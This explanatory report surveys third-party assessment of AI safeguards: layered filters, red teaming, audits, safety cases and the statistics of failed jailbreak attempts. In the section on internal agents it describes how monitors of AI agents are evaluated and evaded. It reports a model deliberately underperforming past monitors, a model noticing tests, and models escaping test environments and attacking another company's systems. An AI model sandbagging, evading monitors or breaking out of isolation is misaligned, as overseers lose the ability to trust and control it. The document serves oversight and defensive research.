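# Independent, repeated third-party assessment of AI safeguards

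## What is third-party assessment of AI safeguards?

In a third-party assessment of AI safeguards, outsiders examine the measures that an AI company relies on to keep its systems from causing serious harm. A safeguard is any technical or organizational measure that prevents, detects or limits such harm. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and having a team close the accounts of people who misuse it. The developer is the company that builds the system and runs its safeguards. A third-party assessor is a person or organization outside the developer that examines its systems or practices and reaches its own conclusions. Assessors include government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms.

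Safeguards are important because the most capable models are general-purpose. The same model that helps a programmer repair a website may be able to help someone else break into it. Developers release such models anyway, expecting the safeguards to prevent misuse.

### The safeguards around a deployed model

Deploying a model means making it available to the public, to selected customers or within the company that built it. Developers usually protect a deployed model with several layers of safeguards, so that someone trying to misuse it who gets past one layer still faces the next.

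The outermost layer limits who gets access. For example, a developer might let only vetted security teams use a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that developers may keep certain dangerous systems for internal use or give only some customers versions with fewer guardrails.

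Suppose a user with access asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen. An input filter, often a separate and smaller model that classifies text, can block the request before the main model processes it. If the request gets through, the main model should decline it because of refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline such requests. If the model answers anyway, an output filter scans the answer and can cut it off. Account monitoring works over days or weeks. A single question about a pathogen may come from a student, but forty variations on it from one account are more suspicious, and the developer can investigate and ban the account.

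AI agents are models that take actions, such as running code or sending email, instead of only producing text, so they need additional safeguards. Permissions and isolation limit what those actions can affect. A coding agent might be allowed to edit the files of one project but need a person's approval to delete a database, and it might run in a sealed computing environment with no internet access. These limits guard against the model's own unintended behavior as well as malicious users, but they sometimes fail. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which models made by Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems.

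How much an outsider can see varies from layer to layer. Anyone with an account can send a model test questions and count the refusals, but the answers don't show how many abusive accounts the developer catches or whether the environment around an internal agent is sealed. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole. This mistake is easy to make with safeguards because refusals are the easiest part to test. A high refusal rate is poor evidence that a company's safeguards work as a whole, since its account monitoring may be understaffed.

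### What a model could do, and what stops it

A safeguard assessment measures how well safeguards restrict what a model can do, while a capability evaluation measures what the model could do without them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, these companies usually start by testing whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

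Because of this order, a model that wrongly scores below the threshold may never get the stronger safeguards, so there will be nothing for anyone to assess. Such errors are a real possibility. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was about a year old when it wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be drawing out the full abilities that a motivated user might reach.

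Capability tests and safeguard tests also overlap in practice. A model that refuses to answer scores badly on a capability test even if it knows the answer, so the institute lists breaking safeguards among its ways of measuring capability. Capability evaluators get past the refusals so that they can test what the model can do, while safeguard assessors measure how much skill and time getting past them takes.

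A capability finding also shapes what the safeguards have to do. The institute designs its tests around specific pathways to harm and the people who might follow them. If the concern is misuse by an inexperienced person, the test questions should be ones that person would ask. Safeguards should also be assessed with specific people in mind, because a filter that stops a curious teenager may do little against a well-funded group with months to work on it.

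### Who assesses, and why outsiders

The terms first-party, second-party and third-party assessment come from product testing and quality management. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own work. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a stake in the product, typically as a customer who wants to check it before buying. "Second-party" is also used for contractors who test to the developer's instructions. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is independent of both seller and buyer.

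In AI, the line between second-party and third-party work is blurry. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for outside assessors: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own tests by rerunning them, reviewing the methods or following the reasoning from results to decisions. In robustness, the assessor applies methods of its own choosing, including attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, outside specialists add expertise or labor to the developer's testing, which the Forum says is less about evaluating safety claims. A company can therefore report that it worked with outside experts even if none of them reached an independent verdict.

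The basic case for such a verdict starts with the developer's conflicting interests. Brundage and colleagues write that developers compete on capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. This can put pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine or to sign off early. Even honest teams can miss problems, because close-knit groups talk themselves out of doubts and the people who built a safeguard are not the most likely to imagine how it fails.

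Much of the evidence about AI safeguards cannot be published for everyone to check, so someone has to examine it on the public's behalf. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: some of it would be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The commercial reason is more convenient for a company, but the security reason is hard to dismiss, because a full account of how a filter decides what to block would also help people evade it.

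The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors can complement internal safety work but not replace it, and that few organizations can do the work rigorously and securely. The Forum represents the companies being assessed, so its view warrants some skepticism, but a developer's staff do know their own systems better than outsiders will. In a few fields, government assessors have the advantage because they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and the people who seek them, which most companies lack. Brundage and colleagues also note that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes found safety issues that developers then addressed.

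Even when an outside assessor sees the evidence, keeping it secret means the public must take the assessor's word. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although it covered the pace of research rather than safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

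### Evaluation, red teaming, audit and certification

Writers on AI use terms such as "assessment," "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, often as synonyms. Brundage and colleagues distinguish them. They use "assessment" most broadly, for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or company. Assessment consists of evaluation and verification, and an audit is an especially systematic assessment. The table adds red teaming and certification, and applies each term to the same imaginary safeguard, a filter meant to block help with biological weapons.

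| Activity | What the assessor does | Applied to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures or analyzes properties of a system or organization | Sends it thousands of harmful and harmless requests and counts how many of each it blocks |
| Verification | Confirms whether a specific claim is true | Checks that the filter runs on every product the developer named |
| Red teaming | Tries to defeat the safeguard, with the owner's permission | Has specialists spend weeks trying to get useful help past it |
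| Audit | Examines records, technology and claims systematically, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the developer meets a standard | Compares test results, staffing and change records with the developer's published safety policy |
| Certification | States formally that the system or organization met a fixed standard when examined | Issues a certificate for the version examined |

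No single activity can replace the others. Automated evaluation takes little labor and covers many areas, but the AI Security Institute warned against making strong claims from it alone, because it does not reflect how people actually use a model. Expert red teaming goes deeper but takes far more labor, so it covers fewer areas, and testers usually run each scenario only once. The institute therefore tested in tiers. It first ran automated tests for a few days, then followed up worrying or surprising results with manual work that could take several weeks.

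Certification differs from the other forms of assessment because it needs a settled standard to certify against. In its early account, the institute judged the science too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Audits have a milder version of the same problem. Brundage and colleagues want audits to become routine, but concede that companies must first have meaningful standards to meet.

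### Two senses of adequacy

"Adequate" can describe the safeguards or the assessment of them, and the two are easy to confuse.

Safeguards are adequate if they are good enough for the developer's intended use. The Frontier Model Forum says that whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how the developer deploys the model and on the wider risk landscape. To make this judgment checkable, an assessor needs a safeguard requirement, which states the outcome that the safeguards must achieve against named kinds of misuser or failure. For example, a requirement could start from "A person with a biology degree and a month to spare cannot get meaningful help toward making a pathogen", but "The model is safe" would not be enough.

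An assessment is adequate if it is good enough to support its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how confident a skeptical outsider can be in an auditor's findings, given the access, evidence and methods behind them. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company provides on trust. At the fourth and highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible. The scale rates the audit rather than the safeguards, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

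Finding a flaw would be unwelcome news for the company but useful to everyone else. A weak assessment that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, or the assessor may have had only two days and a public account, and missed a failure that a third day of testing would have exposed. The report would look much the same in both cases. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in safety reasoning. Better access helps, but an assessor can have plenty of it and still produce little useful evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests.

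### From proposals to company commitments

The idea predates most of the models it now applies to. In April 2020, Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which explored ways for outsiders to check what AI developers say about their systems. One suggestion was to give third-party auditors privileged and secure access to private information, and the paper called for a task force to work out how to conduct and fund such audits.

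Governments were next to start testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began building its testing team in November 2023. In its first year or so, it tested four language models from major companies, ran several tests of models before their release, and agreed to joint testing with its American counterpart. Safeguards were one of its four areas of work, alongside misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems.

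Progress on access was slower. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, most third-party assessments still relied on public information and products. Developers who gave assessors non-public access generally did so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw.

In embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, committed the company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, one of several such promises made in September 2026. He said a team of outside evaluators would get ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He was responding partly to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

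On September 29 the heads of six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino reports that the Accord describes four layers of control: the company's own controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives reports on all of these. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also described the terms as calling for self-policing, along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

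Some tension remains between policing oneself and hiring an outside auditor. Anthropic began giving METR staff the promised access in October. OpenAI started a pilot with four outside organizations in November, which many safety researchers thought far narrower than what its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Amodei no longer wants to rely on voluntary promises, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

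## What should an assessor of deployment safeguards check?

The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, but that agreement leaves open what the auditors will check. They could start with a method from the AI Security Institute. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles for testing misuse safeguards, the technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The institute wrote the principles for developers to apply to their own safeguards, but each one produces written material that an outsider can ask to see.

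### The AI Security Institute's five principles

The first principle is that the developer should state what its safeguards must achieve. The institute's summary, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, suggests turning rules the developer has already published into requirements for the safeguards. For example, a usage policy might ban users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The requirement would then be that the safeguards prevent users from doing so, which shifts responsibility from the user to the developer. The institute also wants developers to state which threat actors they have in mind and what they are assuming.

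An assessor would ask for these requirements in writing and compare them with the developer's published safety policy to find promises that no requirement covers. The policy may contain few promises specific enough to compare. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that companies do not generally make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the loss of human control over AI, where the science is especially young, but vague claims about misuse are also hard to verify.

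Next, the assessor reviews the plan that lists the safeguards, checking that each one exists and that every requirement has at least one safeguard to meet it. The institute groups safeguards by what they do. System safeguards, such as filters, keep a person who already has access from getting harmful behavior out of the model. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep dangerous people from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. Maintenance deserves a close look because it is easy to leave out, and a filter that passes every test can become useless within months if nobody is responsible for updating it.

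The institute accepts that developers need not share every commercially sensitive detail with everyone involved, so the assessor may see only part of the plan. The method does not cover protection against theft of the model.

The third principle concerns evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can come from red teaming, from fixed sets of test requests, or from AI tools that attack the safeguards automatically. The institute considers outsiders important at this stage, either to gather evidence or to judge what the developer has gathered. An assessor should ask for the individual test requests and results as well as the summary, and for a record of who did the testing, for how long and with what access. The assessor should also check the tests. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it," and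 a filter tested only on blunt requests will look better than it is.

Safeguards that are good enough at release may later become inadequate, for example because people find new jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past them. The fourth principle is therefore a plan for regular reassessment. An assessor would want the plan to include dates, a person responsible and the events that trigger an early retest.

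Last, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes down why. The most developed form of this justification is a safety case, and the institute works through an example in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The institute sees value in showing the justification to outside parties for criticism and in publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

Much of what the assessor reads at this point will be the developer's judgment. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the developer decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels it to disclose these as decisions. An assessor can ask about them directly, for example who decided to stop testing and what the testers had found in the week before.

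The five principles organize the developer's documents, but a developer could follow all of them and still accidentally leave a filter out of half its products. To discover this, an assessor has to examine the safeguards as they operate.

### Seven questions for a deployed safeguard

A full check of a safeguard in use covers seven questions:

1. Does the safeguard requirement cover the right threats?
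2. Which traffic, products and models does the safeguard reach?
3. How well does it hold up against determined effort?
4. How often does it stop legitimate users, and what does that cost them?
5. Do its alerts reach someone who acts in time?
6. Did the testers examine the configuration now in use?
7. Do staff follow the written procedure?

Suppose a developer has a filter to stop its chatbot from helping with biological weapons. The developer says it blocks 98% of harmful requests, and an assessor comes in to check.

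The assessor first asks what the 98% is meant to show. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. OpenAI also wants each claim to state the risks and circumstances it covers, its assumptions and where it stops holding. The 98% claim is specific enough, but it lacks most of the rest. The developer's written requirement is that the safeguards must prevent people with no scientific training from getting meaningful help toward making a pathogen. However, the developer's own capability tests found that the model is most useful to people who already know some biology, and the requirement leaves them out. After some discussion, the developer extends it to cover a biology graduate who works on the problem full-time for a month.

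The assessor should also check how much of the company's traffic the filter covers. The filter runs on the chatbot, which carries 80% of the traffic. It does not run on the interface that lets other businesses build the model into their own products, which carries the other 20%. If harmful requests were spread evenly, the filter would block 98% of 80%, or about 78% of the total. The actual share would probably be lower, because people who fail on the chatbot will look for somewhere else to ask.

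Guardrails on a general-purpose model may not carry over to the applications that other companies build on it, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, noted in its 2024 comments on draft US guidance for developers. The assessor should ask for a list of every product, model version, language and file type through which a request can reach the model, then send test requests through each of them, since the list may be wrong.

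### Determined misusers and ordinary users

The 98% came from sending each of 1,000 prewritten requests through the filter once, but a person who wants a pathogen will try more than once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that safeguards that block direct requests may fail against indirect ones. It also says testers of widely available models must consider what unsophisticated users can achieve through persistence.

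So the assessor recruits two biology graduates with no background in security, like the person in the requirement, and pays them to try for a month. If they find a reliable way past the safeguards on the ninth day, the safeguards have failed the one-month requirement, even though the 98% figure is still accurate. If they find nothing, the assessor can conclude only that these two people did not succeed. The Forum concedes that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams can miss a method.

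It also helps to know which layer stopped a request. When the AI Security Institute red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI disabled some of them for the testers. With the same arrangement, the assessor in the example could learn whether the model would have refused the request without the filter.

An assessor should measure false alarms separately, because even with a low false-alarm rate, most blocked requests can be harmless. Suppose the chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter stops 98 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, or roughly 510 false alarms for every harmful request stopped.

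The average also doesn't show how unevenly false alarms affect users. A vaccine researcher may set off a biology filter every day, even if most programmers never do. The assessor should measure the rate separately for people who do legitimate biology, and check whether those who are blocked get an explanation, whether they can appeal, and whether they can lose their accounts after repeated blocks. False alarms are also a safety problem, because a developer that is losing customers over them will be tempted to make the filter less sensitive.

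### Alerts, settings and staff

A developer might send any account with five blocked requests in a week to a human reviewer. If this flags 400 accounts a day and two reviewers can each check 60, the backlog grows by 280 accounts a day. After a month, 8,400 accounts are waiting, and at 120 reviews a day a newly flagged account will wait ten weeks. By then its owner may have finished any misuse. An assessor could calculate this delay from the queue, or measure it by running a suspicious-looking test account, with the developer's permission, and timing how long reviewers take to suspend it.

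Then the assessor compares the filter's current settings with those in the test report and finds that an engineer lowered its sensitivity two weeks after release because customers were complaining. Nobody meant to mislead anyone. The engineer and the person who wrote the test report work on different teams, and neither thought to tell the other. But the report's 98% figure was measured at the old settings, so the assessor has to rerun at least a sample of the original requests on the live product.

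Good records make such mismatches easier to spot. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessors should disclose: the system they tested, its tools and the software that ran the test, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The type of system matters as much as the version. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests reveal little about an agent that can browse the web and run code. CDT asked in 2024 for red teams to work in realistic deployment environments, for much the same reason.

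Last, the assessor should check whether people follow the procedure. At this company, a biologist must approve the return of any suspended account. The assessor draws 50 restored accounts at random and finds a biologist's approval for 31 of them. The assessor learns from interviews that approvals are missing because the only biologist with access to the system works three days a week. Red teaming would not have revealed this problem, and the assessor did not need access to the model to find it.

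The assessor can now report that the 98% was accurate when the developer measured it, and that the safeguards do not meet the requirement.

### Models at work inside the company

A filter on a public chatbot doesn't cover the agents a developer uses internally. Models used inside the company may have fewer guardrails than public ones, and some can reach production code, launch training runs or access model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three areas an outside assessor could examine there: monitoring, security controls and permissions, and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The table lists the individual targets in each area.

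| Target | What the assessor would check | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor coverage | Whether monitoring reaches the agents that could do the most damage | The share of agent traffic monitored, and the rules for assigning stronger or weaker monitors |
| Monitor accuracy | Whether monitors flag harmful behavior, including behavior that an agent tries to hide | Live monitors to red-team, and samples of past flags |
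| Escalation and review | Whether flags reach the right reviewer quickly enough to prevent harm | Review queues, counts of discarded flags, incident logs |
| Security controls | Whether isolation contains an agent when monitoring fails | Live test environments, and the rules on which agents need isolation |
| Permissions and credentials | Whether agents can reach tools, data or computing power that their tasks do not require | Access records, and records of who approved increases |
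| Training incentives | Whether training rewards bad behavior, such as exploiting flaws in the grading | Versions of the model saved during training, and a random sample of training tasks |
| Behavior in use | Whether signs of misalignment appear after deployment | Samples of transcripts and flags |
| Future models | Whether current alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve months | Interviews with researchers, and procedures for handling a model that may be misaligned |

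An assessor should check similar things for monitoring as for the filter, because a reassuring average can mislead here too. The assessor needs to know what the unmonitored traffic contains as well as how much of it there is. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

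A monitor's accuracy depends partly on the information it has access to. Charnock and colleagues cite research by METR in which monitors caught 52% of bad behavior on average without access to the agent's reasoning and 80% with it. That advantage may not last, because OpenAI found that its Astra model, when told to, could deliberately underperform in ways that escaped even monitors designed to catch this. So the assessor has to test whether the written reasoning still helps monitors catch bad behavior, and repeat the test when the model changes.

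The review that follows a flag gets less attention than the flagging itself. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring and sometimes updates filters without measuring how many real cases they still catch. An assessor could check both by following a sample of flags from start to finish.

To test security controls, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling capable models to try to escape the environments that the company actually uses, then checking whether anyone notices and how long that takes. They would also examine why some agents are less isolated than others, since Anthropic reports isolating only some of its internal agents in such environments. As far as they know, nobody has tried an outside assessment of this kind, which would need access to details that companies guard closely.

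Alignment is harder to assess, partly because a finished model may no longer show what happened during training. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model could later stop making such remarks while still noticing tests, and an assessor who saw only the released version could not tell. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to have versions saved during training.

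The last target in the table is closer to forecasting than to checking. Interviews can usefully establish whether a company's researchers expect their methods to work in a year, but the researchers may be wrong. Testing the methods independently would provide better evidence, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these tests would require substantial computing resources and expertise comparable to that of the company's senior researchers.

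### What the lists leave out

The Frontier Model Forum groups assessments by three purposes: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. This scheme covers why an assessment is done more than what the assessor should check. The filter example shows how much each type of assessment would establish.

In a confirmation exercise, an assessor who reran the developer's tests under the original settings would have got the same 98%. A review of the test methods would have caught the reliance on prewritten requests. The Forum wants reviewers to ask similar questions, such as whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. A review of the developer's overall reasoning might have caught the generalization from one product to all of them. But none of these would reliably have uncovered the missing approvals. The Forum admits that documents describe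 how a system is meant to work and give limited insight into how it performs in practice.

Robustness testing would have found the route that took nine days. Supplementation would have brought in biologists to help the developer, and they might have improved the filter without giving a verdict on it. The Forum's report also excludes general auditing and regulatory compliance, the kinds of work most likely to involve checking whether staff follow procedures.

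OpenAI's September 2026 priorities go further. They name four areas for outside assessors, including the company's safety cases and its set of safeguards. Constantin reports that assessors of the safety cases would check whether the evidence holds up, whether the team followed the conditions in the document, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide the work by expertise. However, there may not yet be a finished document to assess, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star."

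OpenAI wants assessors of safeguards to have "grey box" access, meaning they know more about the system than an ordinary user but cannot see everything. The assessors would test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and whether they stop the model from giving people substantial new abilities in cyberattacks and biology. Neither test covers legitimate users whom the safeguards wrongly block. OpenAI also published seven principles for how assessors should work, under which developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

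The other two lists are deliberately narrower. The AI Security Institute's principles concern people who misuse a model, so they do not cover an agent that causes harm unprompted. Charnock and colleagues cover such agents, but only inside the company, and leave other subjects, such as protecting model weights from theft, for future assessments.

A more basic objection applies to all four. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully.

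It is reasonable to test biological safeguards first, because few organizations can do this work and an engineered pathogen could kill a very large number of people. But that doesn't justify calling a company's safeguards adequate when nobody has tested the rest. Anthropic's examples of harms that a safety evaluation can cover include a user who asks for instructions on self-harm and a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. A requirement about malicious groups would miss both, because neither user is a threat actor in the usual sense. The imaginary chatbot could pass all seven checks on its biological filter and still give a thousand people dangerous advice about medication.

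CDT's objection applies mostly to the choice of requirement, because every later check is limited to what that requirement covers. An assessor should not assume that the developer's requirements cover everything that matters. User complaints, incident reports and conversations with doctors or teachers can show which harms are already occurring. The assessor can then list publicly any of these harms that no requirement covers, even if there is no time to test for them.

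## How strong must the evidence be before safeguards count as adequate?

If two biology graduates attack a chatbot's safeguards for a month and fail, the assessor has some evidence that the safeguards work, but can't yet call them adequate. That judgment also depends on how many people would try the same thing after release, how much harm a success would do, and how much harm is tolerable. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* shows one way to combine these factors, using an example from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025).

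### The example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues write one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer wants to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, which they call T. The argument makes three claims:

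1. The assistant could push risk above T only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
2. Risk from that pathway stays below T as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its procedures.
3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place and working.

Most of the evidence supports the claim that the pathway stays below T. To establish this claim, the developer must show that its tests don't understate the risk, that the estimate for the coming month is below T, and that it can fix a growing problem within that month. Each of these points depends on narrower ones, for example that the test requests resemble what real misusers would ask and that the testers are more skilled than novices.

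The claim that there is only one dangerous pathway has much weaker support, since it rests on experts' reading of the capability tests. If there is another pathway that nobody thought of, the conclusion could be wrong even if the rest of the argument is correct. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this as a general weakness of safety cases. Engineers developed them for mature technologies with well-understood hazards. A safety case for a new technology cannot rule out unknown risks, so it may create a false sense of safety.

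### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer first asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of the pathway. Red teamers then try to get useful answers to these requests from the safeguarded assistant, in any order and wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). For each red teamer, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

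Account bans would interrupt red teaming, so Clymer and colleagues measure the delay from bans separately. When a red teamer does something that would lead to a ban, the developer leaves the account open but adds time to that person's total. A different team finds out how much to add by testing how long it takes to get a new account. If a replacement takes three days and a red teamer would have lost five accounts, the developer adds 15 days.

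The developer then feeds the curves into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the assistant adds to the harm that misusers would cause anyway. Risk in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is just the average chance of success across patient and impatient misusers. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, and the developer compares it with T.

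Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. Suppose a novice needs answers to 40 requests and can use two a day. Without safeguards this takes 20 days. If the red-team curves show that getting past the safeguards for 40 requests takes another 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 80. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only 5% would persist for 80, the safeguards have stopped nine-tenths of the people who would have got that far. (These numbers are invented.)

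This is a simplification, and Clymer and colleagues say that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that time is the only thing the assistant changes, and that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues argue that a developer can compensate by choosing values that overstate the risk.

The developer sets the risk threshold T by turning the verbal risk levels in its safety policy into numbers, such as expected deaths or financial damage per year. The safeguards are meant to reduce a highly capable model's risk to that of a weaker model that the policy would allow without them. Clymer and colleagues do not say how high T should be, so the safety case is only as demanding as the developer's policy.

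### Updating the estimate after release

After release, the people looking for weaknesses can far outnumber any red team, and some will share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working for as long as the assistant is available, using any methods that have appeared online or on black markets. Suppose a red teamer finds a method that cuts the delay in the last example from 60 days to two. The developer puts the new curve into the uplift model, and the estimated risk jumps. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

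To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure in which someone releases a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks nearly any request. In the simulation, risk took three months to climb past T, because novices who gained full access still needed time to make use of it. A repair within one month would therefore come soon enough. However, the three-month figure comes from illustrative settings, and they call the one-month limit arbitrary. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be too slow. They leave such fast threats as an open problem.

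### What 300 failed attempts show

In many simpler safeguard tests, all of the testers' attempts fail, and the developer reports a success rate of zero. The true rate is probably higher, and there is a standard way to calculate how much higher it could be.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

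(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operating on more than 30 patients without complications.

After 300 failed attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail only about 5% of the time, so the assessor can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But 1% isn't very reassuring, because at that rate someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts.

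How much a clean test result shows depends on how rare failures must be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass a widely used 520-request test with no failures 59% of the time. Kaur maintains that such tests are still useful, since a few hundred requests are enough to check for failures that happen about once in 100 tries. Developers need other kinds of evidence for rare and catastrophic failures.

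The 3/n rule also holds only if the attempts are independent, and test requests often aren't. Developers tend to write many variations on a few templates, so a filter that blocks one variation will probably block the others. If the 300 requests come in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides 300 by 1.9. The test is then equivalent to about 158 independent requests, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

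Human attackers violate the assumption more severely because they learn. A red teamer uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. Kaur counts each red teamer's whole campaign as one trial, so 300 attempts by three red teamers count as three trials. If all three campaigns fail, the exact 95% upper bound on a campaign's success rate is 63%, which rules out very little.

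Software testers have the same problem with automated tools that learn as they search. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that such a tool should become more likely to find a flaw the longer it runs, contrary to the usual statistical assumption. Searching for longer may partly remedy this. In experiments reported in *STADS* (2018), the resulting bias was largest early in a search and shrank as discoveries slowed, so estimates from a long search were more trustworthy than those from the first few hours. However, those tools were testing ordinary programs, and it is unclear how well the finding applies to people attacking an AI model.

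Attackers also share what they learn. Suppose the true success rate is one in 1,000, well below the 1% bound, and 2,000 people make one attempt each. If they work alone, about two should succeed. If they instead try one after another, and the first to succeed publishes a method that works for everyone, there is an 86% chance that someone finds a method, and the expected number of successes rises from two to about 1,140. The 300 failed attempts tested only how hard it is to find a method, so they provide no evidence about how easily one spreads.

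Forecasting can help testers estimate risk across more requests than they can run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, including requests that usually failed, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. Forecasting does not help with attackers who learn, and the simulated attackers in this study did not adapt to failure.

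### A worked example of expected harm

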